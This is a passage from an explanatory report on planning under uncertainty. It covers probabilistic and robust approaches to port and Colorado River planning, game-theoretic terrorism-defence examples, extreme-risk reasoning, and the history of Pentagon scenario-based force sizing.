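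Two published sets of sea-level projections implied a chance of 14% to 16% for the first condition. For the overall chance to reach 7%, the other two conditions would each need a chance of about 67% or more. The port had never kept a terminal for 50 years, and the required increase in storm surges was at the high end of the evidence, so the team advised against protection. A conventional analysis, with probabilities for nearly everything, led to the same advice. In that analysis, the chance that protection would pay was no more than 16%, even for a terminal that lasted 100 years.

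The advice is less secure than the agreement between the two methods suggests. Multiplying the three chances assumes that the conditions are independent, but a warmer climate could bring both faster sea-level rise and larger surges. If the first condition always brought the third, a 50% chance of a long-lived terminal would be enough to justify protection. The 7% figure also depends on treating all the cases within each group as equally likely. Sriver and colleagues point out that the figure would be higher if the cases with the largest savings were less likely than the rest.

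The method showed the port which facts could change its decision, especially the terminal's lifetime and the growth of storm surges. The 500 runs took a few minutes on a laptop, though larger models can take much longer. Sriver and colleagues accept that a conventional analysis is simpler when planners trust their probabilities.

#### Water plans for the Colorado River

The US government recently used a similar approach to plan water releases from the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to its draft plan, explains that scientists agree the river will probably carry less water but disagree about how likely any particular flow is. The Bureau therefore tested each operating plan in 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs.

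One of the tests showed that the Supply Driven plan would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The dam can no longer generate electricity if the lake falls ten feet below that level. The river recently averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year over the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, so planners don't need a precise probability to take such a drought seriously.

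In the final version of its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation blames earlier probabilistic projections for contributing to insufficient protection against the current drought. The criticism is serious because the agency had relied on such projections. But projections that gave more weight to dry futures might have given a better warning, so the criticism is stronger against the probabilities used in the earlier projections than against probabilities in general.

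The Bureau also ranks plans by the share of futures in which they meet a goal, and that share depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose plan A succeeds in 90% of wet futures and 20% of dry ones, while plan B succeeds in 75% and 50%. With equal numbers of wet and dry futures, B has the higher success rate, 62.5% to 55%. With three wet futures for every dry one, A has the higher rate, 72.5% to about 69%. The mix of futures therefore weights the results, even if nobody calls the weights probabilities. The final version reduces this problem by also reporting the main results separately for four levels of dryness.

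#### Finding a plan that fails less badly

Once planners know where a plan fails, they can look for a cheap addition that helps there. Suppose the health ministry could pay a factory $1 a year per course to stay ready to make the last 16 million courses, and the factory could deliver half of them in time. With 4 million courses in stock, the expected cost would be about $97 million, including making the drugs, compared with $120 million for the stock alone. This would remain the cheapest of the three options for any worst-case chance between about 0.4% and 3.5%, so the ministry would no longer need to know whether the true chance was above or below 2%.

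### Why attackers upset fixed probabilities

The chance of a deliberate attack, unlike that of an influenza outbreak, may depend on how much medicine a ministry holds. An attacker who learns that the ministry has 20 million courses of one antibiotic can choose a bacterium that resists it. An attack for which the ministry has bought nothing then becomes more likely, and one that the antibiotic could treat becomes less likely.

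Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. A defender who expects attack B because it is more likely to succeed will use all the protection on B's target.

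Now suppose the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. The table shows each attack's chance of success multiplied by the deaths it would cause.

| Defence | Expected deaths from attack A | Expected deaths from attack B | Attack chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Heavy against B | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Light against both | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

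The defender who concentrated on B expected 60,000 deaths but should have expected 300,000, because the attacker switches to A. Splitting the budget limits the expected deaths to 120,000.

Splitting can be better even if the attacker knows nothing about the defences. In Brown and Cox's own version, the attacker wants only to succeed and can find out in advance whether attack B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000:

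0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender's estimates of success were correct, but the attacker acted on better information. If research could change the attacker's estimate of B's chance of success only a little, for example to 40% or 80%, B would always remain the better choice and defending only against B would be right.

When defenders don't know what an attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. On their figures, defending only against B leads to 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't do any research, 180,000 if the attacker can investigate B, and 342,000 if the attacker can investigate both A and B and prefers A when both would work. Splitting the budget leads to 120,000 in the first case and 144,000 in the other two. Splitting is therefore the safer choice, although it leads to 60,000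 more expected deaths if the attacker can't do any research.

#### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Much official analysis of terrorism in the United States has used the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it then does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on this formula can misdirect spending on protection. One reason is that the three factors may depend on each other. Suppose a fence stops 90% of intruders while guards are on duty and 10% while they are away, and that they are away half the time. Tests at random times would put the vulnerability at 50%. An attacker who waits for the guards to leave has a 90% chance of success, so the formula would understate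 the risk by almost half.

Past attacks can mislead planners too. Brown and Cox invented the following record of successful attacks to show how.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both kinds of attacker. It looks weaker in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the B attacks. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed and strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push both groups towards B, a larger share of attacks will succeed.

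Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article Brown and Cox were answering, consider expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. That is reasonable for a rough comparison of targets, but much less so for dividing a budget, because spending changes where attackers go. Brown and Cox would rather put money into helping systems such as power grids keep working or recover quickly, which helps after a storm as well as an attack.

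### Very small chances of extreme loss

Under the cost-loss rule, a single very unlikely catastrophe can determine the size of the requirement. Suppose experts give a 1-in-100,000 chance that, next year, a disease will infect all 300 million people in a country and kill almost everyone who goes untreated. If the ministry values each life at $10 million, it should hold a $10 course of treatment whenever the chance of needing it is above one in a million. The experts' estimate is ten times that, so the requirement rises from 4 million courses to 300 million and the cost from $40 million to $3 billion.

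There are good reasons to accept such a result. People wear seat belts although the chance of dying on any one journey is well below one in a million, because wearing one takes almost no effort and death is a very large loss. A country that loses most of its population can't use the experience to plan better next time. The National Academies' *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022) uses expected harm to rank shortages of medical products, but also allows for protecting the public against unlikely catastrophes such as nuclear attacks.

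The economist Martin Weitzman made a stronger argument in his 2009 work on climate change. He argued that when evidence is scarce, the probability of ever-larger losses may fall more slowly than the losses grow, so extreme cases dominate the expected loss. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and about how much people would pay to avoid disaster.

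Critics object to letting small chances dominate because anyone can invent a loss large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem in 2009 with "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises his victim an enormous reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing it over look worthwhile. A ministry faces the same problem if each department can describe a disaster that would kill everyone.

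One response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, and such a man doesn't worry about that risk. This blocks the mugger's argument, but like any screening cut-off, it fails if planners divide events too finely.

Doubt about an estimate can be a reason to spend more. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 900,000, or 11 times the model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A very low number from a doubtful model is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the risk of a catastrophe.

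A limited budget makes the quality of the evidence more important. In the stockpile example, each dollar prevents $10 of expected loss, whether the ministry spends it on the first million courses or on the 300-million stock. But the figure for the first million depends on an estimated 20% chance, which a few decades of outbreaks could test, while the figure for the larger stock depends on an estimated 1-in-100,000 chance, which nobody can check. If the second estimate is 100 times too high, a dollar spent on the larger stock prevents only 10 cents of loss. The ministry therefore has good reason to buy the first million courses before it considers the larger stock. For the catastrophe, it could start with measures that would also help in ordinary outbreaks, such as early detection and factories that can switch quickly to a new drug.

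## How did detailed scenarios serve the Pentagon in sizing its forces?

The US Department of Defense has usually sized its forces using scenarios that specify an enemy, a place and a course of events, but not the probability that the cost-loss rule requires for every scenario. Its experience is a long trial of detailed scenarios without probability ratings, but an uncontrolled one, because enemies, budgets and officials changed over the same period.

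### From colour plans to "two and a half wars"

In the 1920s and 1930s, American military planners wrote separate plans for wars with different countries and gave each country a colour. Japan was orange, Germany black and Britain red, with crimson for Canada. The war with Britain never happened. War Plan Orange correctly anticipated a war with Japan in which American forces would retake territory in the Pacific island by island. However, it assumed that one great fleet battle would settle the war, and no such battle took place. It also underestimated how much submarines and aircraft carriers would matter. A navy that bought ships only for the expected battle would have had too few carriers.

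When war broke out in Europe in 1939, five "Rainbow" plans for fighting several enemies across two oceans replaced the colour plans. President Roosevelt turned this planning into a resource requirement in July 1941, when he asked for an estimate of everything the country would have to produce to defeat its potential enemies.

During the Cold War, planners sized most of the force for a war with the Soviet Union. Troxell (1997), in *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, writes that Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted enough conventional forces for "two and a half wars": a Soviet attack on Western Europe, a Chinese attack on Southeast Asia or Korea, and a smaller crisis elsewhere. The country never raised forces that large, and the Nixon administration lowered the standard to one and a half wars. Both administrations used the largest wars as bounding cases.

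### The two-war standard

The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main bounding case. In April 1991 General Colin Powell, the most senior US military officer, complained that he was running out of villains and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung". Les Aspin, then a congressman, proposed using Desert Storm, the recent campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as a measure. Planners would rate regional enemies in "Iraqi equivalents" and build American forces in units of a "Desert Storm equivalent". One well-documented war would thus represent a whole event class.

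Aspin became Defense Secretary in 1993, and his Bottom-Up Review that year set the standard for the rest of the decade. The United States would keep enough forces to win two nearly simultaneous major regional conflicts. Planners based the requirement on two scenarios, one in Korea and one in Southwest Asia, each with a specified warning time, enemy force, terrain, set of allies and length of war. The second war began about 45 days after the first. In each, American forces would halt an invasion, build up their strength while wearing down the enemy's, win, and then keep order.

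According to Troxell, the Pentagon estimated that one such war would usually take five army divisions, four or five aircraft carrier groups, up to 100 bombers and one or two Marine expeditionary forces, along with fighter aircraft and special forces. Two wars would therefore take ten divisions and eight to ten carrier groups, unless some of these could leave the first war in time for the second. Details such as the 45-day gap can change a requirement, because a shorter gap would leave less time to move ships and aircraft from one war to the other.

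Critics said that two such wars at once were very unlikely, and pointed out that the country hadn't fought two at once even at the height of the Cold War. Troxell, an army colonel who had worked as a force planner, answered that the second half of the force was there to prevent the second war. If the United States could fight only one war, he argued, any other enemy would see a chance to attack as soon as that war began. He counted 22 occasions between 1946 and 1991 when nearly simultaneous crises required American forces. In 1994, while the United States was reinforcing South Korea during a nuclear crisis, it sent troops to Kuwait to deter Iraq.

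Those examples show that American forces are often needed in two places, but not that they need to be able to win two major wars. The deterrence argument is stronger, but it depends on numbers that Troxell doesn't give. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a major regional war starts, and a 10% chance that a second enemy then attacks. The chance of two overlapping wars is 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years. If a one-war force would tempt the second enemy and raise that 10% to 40%, the chance of overlapping wars becomes 2% a year, or about 33% over 20 years. So the critics could be right that two wars were unlikely with the larger force in place, but wrong that the country could safely cut it. The same argument could justify a three-war force, though, so planners also need to estimate how much each addition would deter.

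Other critics accepted the standard but doubted that the country met it. The military writer Harry Summers called it a bluff. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1995 that the planned force would cost about $47 billion more than budgeted over the Pentagon's multi-year planning period, and the Clinton administration later added money. In reply, Troxell cites 1995 Pentagon exercises in which the force was large enough for both wars. Such exercises can test whether a force would win the wars in the scenarios, but they provide little evidence about whether those are the right wars to prepare for.

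### One set of scenarios for all the services

By 2002, Pentagon officials had concluded that planning relied too heavily on the Iraq and Korea pairing. Another problem was that each armed service developed its own scenarios and assumptions to justify its spending, so meetings about priorities became arguments about whose assumptions were right. According to *Defense Strategy* (2019), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, these separate scenarios and assumptions left the Defense Secretary with no objective way to decide between, say, more ships for the Navy and more fighters for the Air Force.

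The department responded with a joint scenario process, known at first as the Analytic Agenda and from 2010 as Support for Strategic Analysis. Michael Fitzsimmons, who took part in it as a staff member and later as a consultant, tells its history in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), published by the U.S. Army War College. The founders wanted common assumptions, a wider range of scenarios, and more involvement by senior leaders. They intended each scenario to be a shared starting point that analysts could then vary, not to predetermine the answers.

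For each threat, three offices wrote three increasingly detailed products.

| Product | Office in charge | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Planning Scenario | The Defense Secretary's policy office | The threat, the enemy's capabilities, American objectives and the main assumptions |
| Concept of operations | The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers | How American forces would fight, and the main units they would use, such as ships and fighter squadrons |
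| Detailed View, also called an analytic baseline | Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), the Defense Secretary's analysis office | A refined estimate of the number and type of every unit needed, for use in the services' computer models |

The guidance called the threats plausible, and GAO mentions no probabilities in its description of the products. The guidance also warned that the forces listed in a concept of operations were not requirements. Each service had to work out its own requirement from the common starting point, and the services did so differently.

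The Army used the scenarios to calculate how many units of each kind it needed. It relied partly on allocation rules, which are numerical statements about what each type of unit can do and how commanders use it. A rule might call for one medical company per brigade, so a war that took ten brigades would need ten medical companies. Senior officers then fitted the total to the money available.

The Navy tested each part of its fleet against the scenario that strained that part the most, so no single scenario had to be the bounding case for every type of ship. It then compared the number of ships needed for that scenario with the number needed for peacetime patrols and chose the larger. If a war required 40 submarines and patrols required 45, the target would be 45. These targets went into the Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan.

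The Air Force left most of the work to specialists in 12 areas, such as air superiority and rapid transport. The Marine Corps based its most recent full review on one scenario, against an enemy nearly as capable as the United States, so any error in that scenario could directly cause errors in the design of the force.

### Likelihood, plausibility and depth

The offices that ran the process never agreed on how likely a scenario had to be to deserve a plan. Fitzsimmons calls answers to this question "entirely subjective and unverifiable". Because the participants worked by consensus, any of them could delay a scenario by disputing an assumption. They disputed matters as large as whether the United States would really send troops to a certain continent and as small as how much aircraft parking an ally would offer at a commercial airport.

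Fitzsimmons goes too far here. Canadian intelligence analysts have made well-calibrated forecasts about questions whose answers soon became known, and planners could at least compare the airport assumption with what the ally had offered in the past. His argument is stronger when applied to whether a particular major war will occur, since such wars are too rare for anyone to check the estimates. But even with the probabilities left out, planners still argued about likelihood, without having to state their own estimates.

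They also disagreed about whether to study a few scenarios closely or many scenarios roughly. Uncertainty about future wars is a reason to study many, but the result of a battle can depend on warning time, access to bases, weapon performance and much else, which is a reason to study each one closely. The department didn't have the staff or budget to do both, and Fitzsimmons found that it tended by habit to do ever more elaborate work on fewer problems. In the first years, the process concentrated on a few traditional major wars, much as planners had in the 1990s.

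In 2005 the policy office made its scenarios much shorter. Officials thought the detail had become too prescriptive, encouraged false precision in later analysis and made it hard for senior leaders to engage with the scenarios. They also stopped listing variables with alternative settings, because analysts hadn't been using them. Some participants saw this as an admission of defeat, since the process existed partly to explore uncertainty.

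The critics had a point, because the office had removed ranges of warning times along with single fixed ones. A single fixed warning time can create false precision, since everything calculated from it looks exact, but a range helps to prevent this. If the United States would need six squadrons near the battlefield with ten days' warning but only two with thirty, anyone who sees both figures knows that the requirement depends on the warning.

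Over the next few years, planners wrote more scenarios, including smaller operations such as counterterrorism. They then combined them into three alternative futures, each with a different series of crises over ten years. These futures helped shape the Pentagon's 2010 defence review, when the process probably had its greatest influence.

In 2011 (2012 according to GAO), Christine Fox, the director of CAPE, stopped her office from producing the most detailed data sets. She wanted the staff for other work and was concerned that the scenarios had become tied to computer models so complicated that even the modellers couldn't fully understand the results. Many officials believed that the services used the models to justify programmes they had already chosen. The models' complexity made this easier, because anyone challenging a result had to find the assumption responsible among a great many.

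### The 2011 strategy review

That same year, the department had to make the kind of decision it had created the process for. In April President Obama asked for another $400 billion in savings over ten years, and in August Congress required slightly more. The Pentagon had to decide which missions it could still afford and what forces those missions required.

The Joint Staff and CAPE each led an analysis. Both offices had helped produce the joint scenarios, but they used existing war plans and data from current operations instead. Leon Panetta, by then Defense Secretary, issued planning guidance, but every reference to the scenarios had been cut in the final edit. In the autumn the policy office tried to bring them back through a new working group, with little success. Regional commanders distrusted the scenarios, some leaders wanted to discuss other wars, and the sets of linked scenarios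 were too complicated for meetings of about two dozen people. The review ended with a war game that used scenarios put together from several sources. Fitzsimmons judges that the joint scenarios had little influence on the resulting strategy or budget.

He watched these events from the inside and checked his account with other participants, so it is good evidence that leaders neglected the scenarios, but weaker evidence that detail was the reason. The existing war plans that leaders preferred were also fairly detailed, and shortening the scenarios in 2005 hadn't won leaders over, although the later integrated sets made the system complicated again. Familiarity probably mattered too. A Defense Secretary dealt with current operations and war plans all the time but saw the joint scenarios only a few times a year. Panetta's predecessor, Robert Gates, had left his deputy to sign all three documents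 that set out the integrated scenarios.

### Where detail helped and where it got in the way

Fitzsimmons concludes that the scenarios were most useful for designing particular programmes and least useful for choosing a strategy or the size of the force. His main reason is that these decisions need different kinds of analysis.

The Pentagon tried to serve both weapons analysts and the Defense Secretary with the same scenario documents. An analyst comparing two air-defence missiles needs to know the terrain, the distances and the number of attacking aircraft, and can hold most assumptions about world politics fixed. The new missile also has to work with the department's other equipment, so existing plans are a sensible constraint. A Defense Secretary deciding whether to give up two army divisions for more submarines has to think about many possible wars and question the assumptions the analyst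 holds fixed. An exact account of one war is of limited help with that decision.

In the audit's example of the narrower kind of question, the Air Force compared how different rates of buying F-35 fighters would affect risk. It found that it could reduce risk by keeping the rate steady and spending the savings on munitions. Fitzsimmons names no programme that the joint scenarios improved, and the scenarios are classified, so outsiders can't easily check the favourable half of his finding.

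He also blames the way the offices negotiated the details. In one of his examples, planners who can't agree whether the Army or the Marines should take on a mission give part of it to each. In another, they reject attacking a target with a swarm of drones because military doctrine doesn't yet cover swarms. Each compromise makes the scenario easier to approve but hides a choice that senior leaders ought to make.

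The negotiations took so long that little time remained for analysis. Managers kept telling the services that the assumptions were only a starting point, but the services fought over them anyway. Fitzsimmons thinks they had good reason to, because in many cases nobody tested any others. A detailed scenario then became the requirement almost by default, even though the people who wrote it had said it should not.

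Some of his evidence suggests that detail is not the whole problem. He cites two studies of McNamara, who introduced much more formal analysis in the 1960s. One compared him with the later Defense Secretary under Nixon, and the other with those under Eisenhower. Both found that the analysis gave him neither more nor less power over the services. Arnold Kanter, who wrote the second study, thought the strategy mattered more. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons, so his officials could reject many requests for conventional forces as inconsistent with the strategy. Kennedy wanted to be able to respond to many kinds of attack, so every service could argue that one of them required its favourite programme.

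Fitzsimmons recommends separating the two uses. The Joint Staff would write detailed scenarios for programme decisions, starting partly from existing war plans. For questions of strategy and force size, the policy office would adapt those scenarios or invent new ones, without needing every other office's approval. This is a reasonable response to the problems he describes, but he couldn't test it, and he accepts that the services could still manipulate the detailed scenarios to protect their programmes.

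### The 2019 audit

GAO examined Pentagon documents, interviewed officials and reached similar conclusions. It found the products too cumbersome to keep up to date. Building and approving the Detailed View for one threat had taken one to two years. By September 2018 no Detailed View was available for any threat, and the Joint Staff had retired all its concepts of operations because they were outdated or inconsistent with the new defence strategy.

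Even after the most detailed product was removed, the services wanted exact data for their models, so some of the detail moved into the concepts of operations, which then took longer to write. All four services told the auditors that they still used the planning scenarios and concepts of operations to prepare their budgets. But they had begun to adapt the concepts separately, so their analyses were no longer comparable.

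GAO's second finding was that the services rarely examined forces very different from those they already planned to buy, and seldom tested the assumptions that mattered most. For example, all four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take at least four years. Officials in the three offices that ran the process said the services had used their role in writing the products to get the forces they favoured into the common starting point. The services were also reluctant to share bolder analyses because they feared losing forces.

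GAO also found that the department had no regular way to compare options across the services. It made most of these choices in the annual budget review, which left time only for limited changes. The Navy proposed enlarging its fleet by up to 25%, and the Air Force wanted 24% more squadrons. Without a comparison across the services, nobody could show whether the country would gain more from the ships or the squadrons.

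The auditors recommended that the department:

- decide which products it needed, with enough detail for a common starting point but enough flexibility to vary it, and keep them current;
- require the services to explore different forces and test specified assumptions;
- establish a way to compare competing analyses and study the services' forces together.

None of this required probability ratings. Testing assumptions would show which could change the requirement, but planners would still have to judge how likely each was to be wrong.

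The Pentagon accepted all three recommendations. It asked GAO to acknowledge that the process had been poorly implemented but was not fundamentally unsound. It also said that the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use. GAO replied that important assumptions remained untested.

Pentagon officials were already trying a looser approach. Bertuca (2019) reports in *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process* that, according to CAPE's Adam Winkleman, analysts now developed several concepts instead of a single answer, and did in a month what had once taken years. Winkleman thought GAO cared too much about having a formal process. GAO's John Pendleton replied that without one, the new approach might not survive a change of leadership. Winkleman also said that the work wasn't yet driving budget decisions, because the offices were less open with each other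 when money was at stake. Its separation from budget decisions may have helped the discussion, but it left unsolved the problem of turning scenarios into requirements.

### What replaced the process

The old process produced its last plan in 2017, and nobody approved it for use. The services then organised a replacement themselves. *Joint Force Operating Scenarios* (Spaeder, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes and defends it. Between January and June 2019, planners from the services and the special operations command wrote a joint concept of operations for a threat scenario approved by the policy office, a step that had typically taken 12 to 18 months under the old process. Analysts published the first results from the accompanying database in February 2020, so the whole effort took a little over a year.

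Spaeder and colleagues argue that detail didn't make the old system fail. A computer simulation of a battle needs exact locations and weapon performance to calculate who wins. In their view, the services had good reason to start from the forces they planned to buy, but should then have examined other forces. The services didn't, because they feared that officials would use the results to cut their current budgets.

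The best evidence from Spaeder and his co-authors dates from July 2019, when the head of the Marine Corps announced a sweeping redesign of his force. The planners changed the Marine units in the scenario without rewriting the campaign, and the Marine Corps then used the scenario in five war games. A detailed scenario can evidently be flexible if its writers keep the military problem separate from the forces meant to solve it. But all the co-authors had worked on military planning, several of them for the Marine Corps, and they were recommending that the Pentagon make the arrangement permanent. The services could vote on the scenario, while the civilian policy office and CAPE could only comment. This gave the most control to the organisations whose budgets depended on the result, which was one of the problems that had led to the creation of a joint process in 2002.

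In April 2021 the Deputy Defense Secretary made supervision more central by creating an Analysis Working Group, which can independently assess any analysis that goes to senior leaders for a decision. A February 2022 memorandum set standards for that analysis. Studies of a joint campaign must include at least one case based on the common starting point, and the department expects others that depart from it. Analysts must offer leaders several options, state their main assumptions, and test how well a new technology would have to perform.

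GAO now lists all three recommendations as implemented. It credits the department with updating important scenarios and publishing new data for them, but notes that the 2022 memorandum doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the products current, which will take sustained attention. The standards address the old habit of relying on a single detailed case. GAO's summary of them doesn't mention probabilities or give an example of the new analysis changing the size or mix of forces.

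The Pentagon has since begun to change its broader process for setting requirements. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, issued under the department's new name, the Department of War, abolishes the manuals for the existing joint process. It requires a council of senior officers to rank the military's main operational problems every year, and a new board to choose some of the highest-ranked problems for analysis in each budget cycle. Ranking makes officials state their priorities, but a ranking alone doesn't show whether the first problem is slightly more likely or serious than the second, or a hundred times more so.

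## Do military planners do better with many simpler scenarios?

The Pentagon's joint process mostly studied a few wars in great detail, because the department lacked the people to study many wars that closely. Paul Davis at RAND had proposed a way to study many wars with less work, by describing each one with a handful of numbers and running the combinations through a simple model.

Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. He accepts that sizing forces for one or two wars worked against the Soviet Union, because that threat was so large and varied that forces built to meet it could do almost anything else. Iraq and North Korea were not such large and varied threats. Planners in the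 1990s assumed larger enemy armies than seemed likely, and thought this was cautious. But a large army takes time to assemble, which gives warning, and their scenarios placed the fighting near bases the United States had already stocked. A smaller, faster attack somewhere else could have been harder to stop.

### From a named war to a scenario space

Davis starts with a list of 15 named wars, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an attack on drug lords in Latin America. For each one, planners list everything that could change the outcome, under six headings: the political background (including warning time and allies), each side's aims and strategy, the size of the forces, how well they fight, the terrain and weather, and any other assumptions in the model. The range of possible combinations of these factors is the "scenario space".

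Planners then pick a mission, decide what counts as success, and run a model across the space to map where a given force succeeds and fails. There can be millions of combinations, so the model has to be simple. One display Davis describes covered about a dozen variables on a personal computer, and he says a good analyst could learn within hours which combinations led to success.

### Halting an invasion

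One of Davis's examples is set in the Persian Gulf. Aircraft and missiles have to halt an invading army within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait, without help from ground troops. Davis reduces the problem to five variables with two values each, which gives 32 combinations. He counts the aircraft and missiles in "shooters", each equivalent to one F-16 fighter, and assumes that 12 more arrive every day.

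A simplified version of the calculation shows how the variables interact. If there are S shooters at the start, each destroys k vehicles a day, and enemy air defences hold them off for the first D days, then by day t they have destroyed

k × [S(t − D) + 6(t² − D²)]

vehicles. The army stops when this total reaches the number of losses it can't bear, and the distance it has covered is its speed multiplied by t. With the starting values in the table, the army stops after about three days and 106 km, close to the goal, and Davis counts this case as a success. Each row changes one value and keeps the others fixed. The distances come from the formula, not from Davis's own model.

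| Variable | Starting value | Changed value | Distance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army's speed | 35 km a day | 70 km a day | 211 km |
| Vehicles to destroy | 1,000 | 3,000 | 218 km |
| Delay caused by air defences | 1 day | 5 days | 227 km |
| Vehicles destroyed per shooter per day | 4 | 8 | 72 km |
| Shooters present at the start | 100 | 200 | 75 km |

With a five-day delay, the army travels 175 km before the first attack on it, so no number of aircraft could meet the goal. A planner who saw this would spend money on breaking through air defences before buying more squadrons. Davis reports that earlier studies had reached a similar conclusion, that an extra division or air wing mattered less than the forces able to fight in the first days, and that the Pentagon's standard scenarios had obscured this.

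Each number also covers many possible situations. An army that stops after losing 1,000 vehicles might be a poorly motivated force of five divisions that gives up after losing a fifth of its vehicles, or a determined force of two divisions that fights until it has lost half. To write a detailed scenario, planners would have to choose one, which would make the event they describe narrower and less likely.

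A simple model can omit something important. The formula above, for example, leaves out the possibility that aircraft are shot down or missiles run out. Davis himself calls simple models "at best simple and at worst simplistic", and wants planners to check them against detailed simulations, war games and evidence from the field. Planners would then use detail to test the model rather than to set the requirement directly.

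### How much of the space to cover

Planners who work from a named war can stop adding forces once they expect to win it. A map of successes and failures across many scenarios has no such stopping point, because every force fails somewhere on it. Davis leaves the question of how much force is enough mostly to budget decisions. He notes that the Pentagon keeps enough capability to drop a brigade by parachute but not a division, because it found few uses for the larger drop and the cost was high. Comparing value with cost in this way is sensible, but planners have to do it separately from the map.

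He also argues that planners can't settle the matter with the probabilities of different wars, because the United States makes some wars unlikely by being ready for them. This is a good objection to using one fixed probability, but planners could estimate the chance of war separately for each size of force, as the argument over a second major war required.

Whoever chooses the range of each variable still has to judge which values are likely enough to matter. In the simplified calculation, 4 of the 32 combinations stop the army within 100 km, and two more miss by 11 km or less. If the two speeds were 50 and 100 km a day instead of 35 and 70, only one combination would succeed. Either pair is defensible, because Davis writes that an invader who meets little resistance on the ground can move at 40 to 100 km a day, and that bombing roads and bridges early might slow it to 35.

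This makes "succeeds in 4 cases out of 32" a poor basis for a requirement, but the map is still useful because the result for any particular speed stays the same. Planners can avoid the problem by asking how likely the failures would have to be to justify more spending, as RAND's analysts do in robust decision making.

Choosing between purchases raises a similar difficulty. Davis's invented scorecard rates each purchase from 0 to 10 on its value in two classes of war, on managing the force, and on deterring enemies and reassuring allies. The existing force scores 5 on every measure. Davis gives one class of war twice the weight of the other but doesn't say whether that is because it is more likely or more serious. He recommends changing the weights to see which purchases rank highly whatever people believe.

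In his example, swapping the weights of the two classes of war leaves the order unchanged. A $50 million package of small bombs comes first, then a $250 million standing headquarters, then $300 million of support for independent brigades. But the order is stable partly because he divides the whole score, including the 5 points that the force would have had without new spending, by the cost. If planners count only the improvement, the headquarters ranks just above the brigades under the original weights, with 7.0 points per billion dollars compared with 6.9. After the swap, the brigades rank higher, with 8.1 compared with 7.0.

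### Why planners still name their enemies

Budgets built on general capabilities are harder to defend. Troxell describes how planners struggle to convince Congress that they have correctly judged how many divisions an uncertain future requires. General Colin Powell had this problem with the post-Cold War plan he developed in the early 1990s. His staff designed a force largely around the expected budget, and other officers then checked whether it could pursue American objectives. Les Aspin, then still in Congress, attacked the approach, saying that nobody could decide which capabilities the country needed without identifying threats that Americans would consider fighting. By late 1992 Powell was defending the same force partly by pointing to Korea and the Persian Gulf.

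Troxell calls the choice between threats and capabilities a "false dichotomy". He argues that no one can do serious force planning without some scenario, stated or implied, because planners have to judge a force against something they expect it to do. They also need to know their objectives and budget, and no pair of scenarios will test a force completely. He would therefore use specific threats, general missions and budgets together.

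Davis largely agrees. He calls the contrast with threat-based planning a red herring, because nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year to insure against an abstract possibility. He objects to relying on one or two fully specified wars. The two men disagree more about how much the requirement should depend on a single version of each war than about whether to name enemies.

The history of American forces for the Persian Gulf supports combining the two. In 1979 a Pentagon study considered several threats to the region and proposed broad capabilities rather than focusing on one threat. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, planners focused almost entirely on a possible Soviet attack on Iran, which never came. Davis, drawing on his own experience, says that successive defence secretaries paid for new transport, a new headquarters and better airfields on Diego Garcia because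 the United States had almost nothing in the region and the cost was modest. He traces the capabilities used against Iraq in 1991 directly to those decisions.

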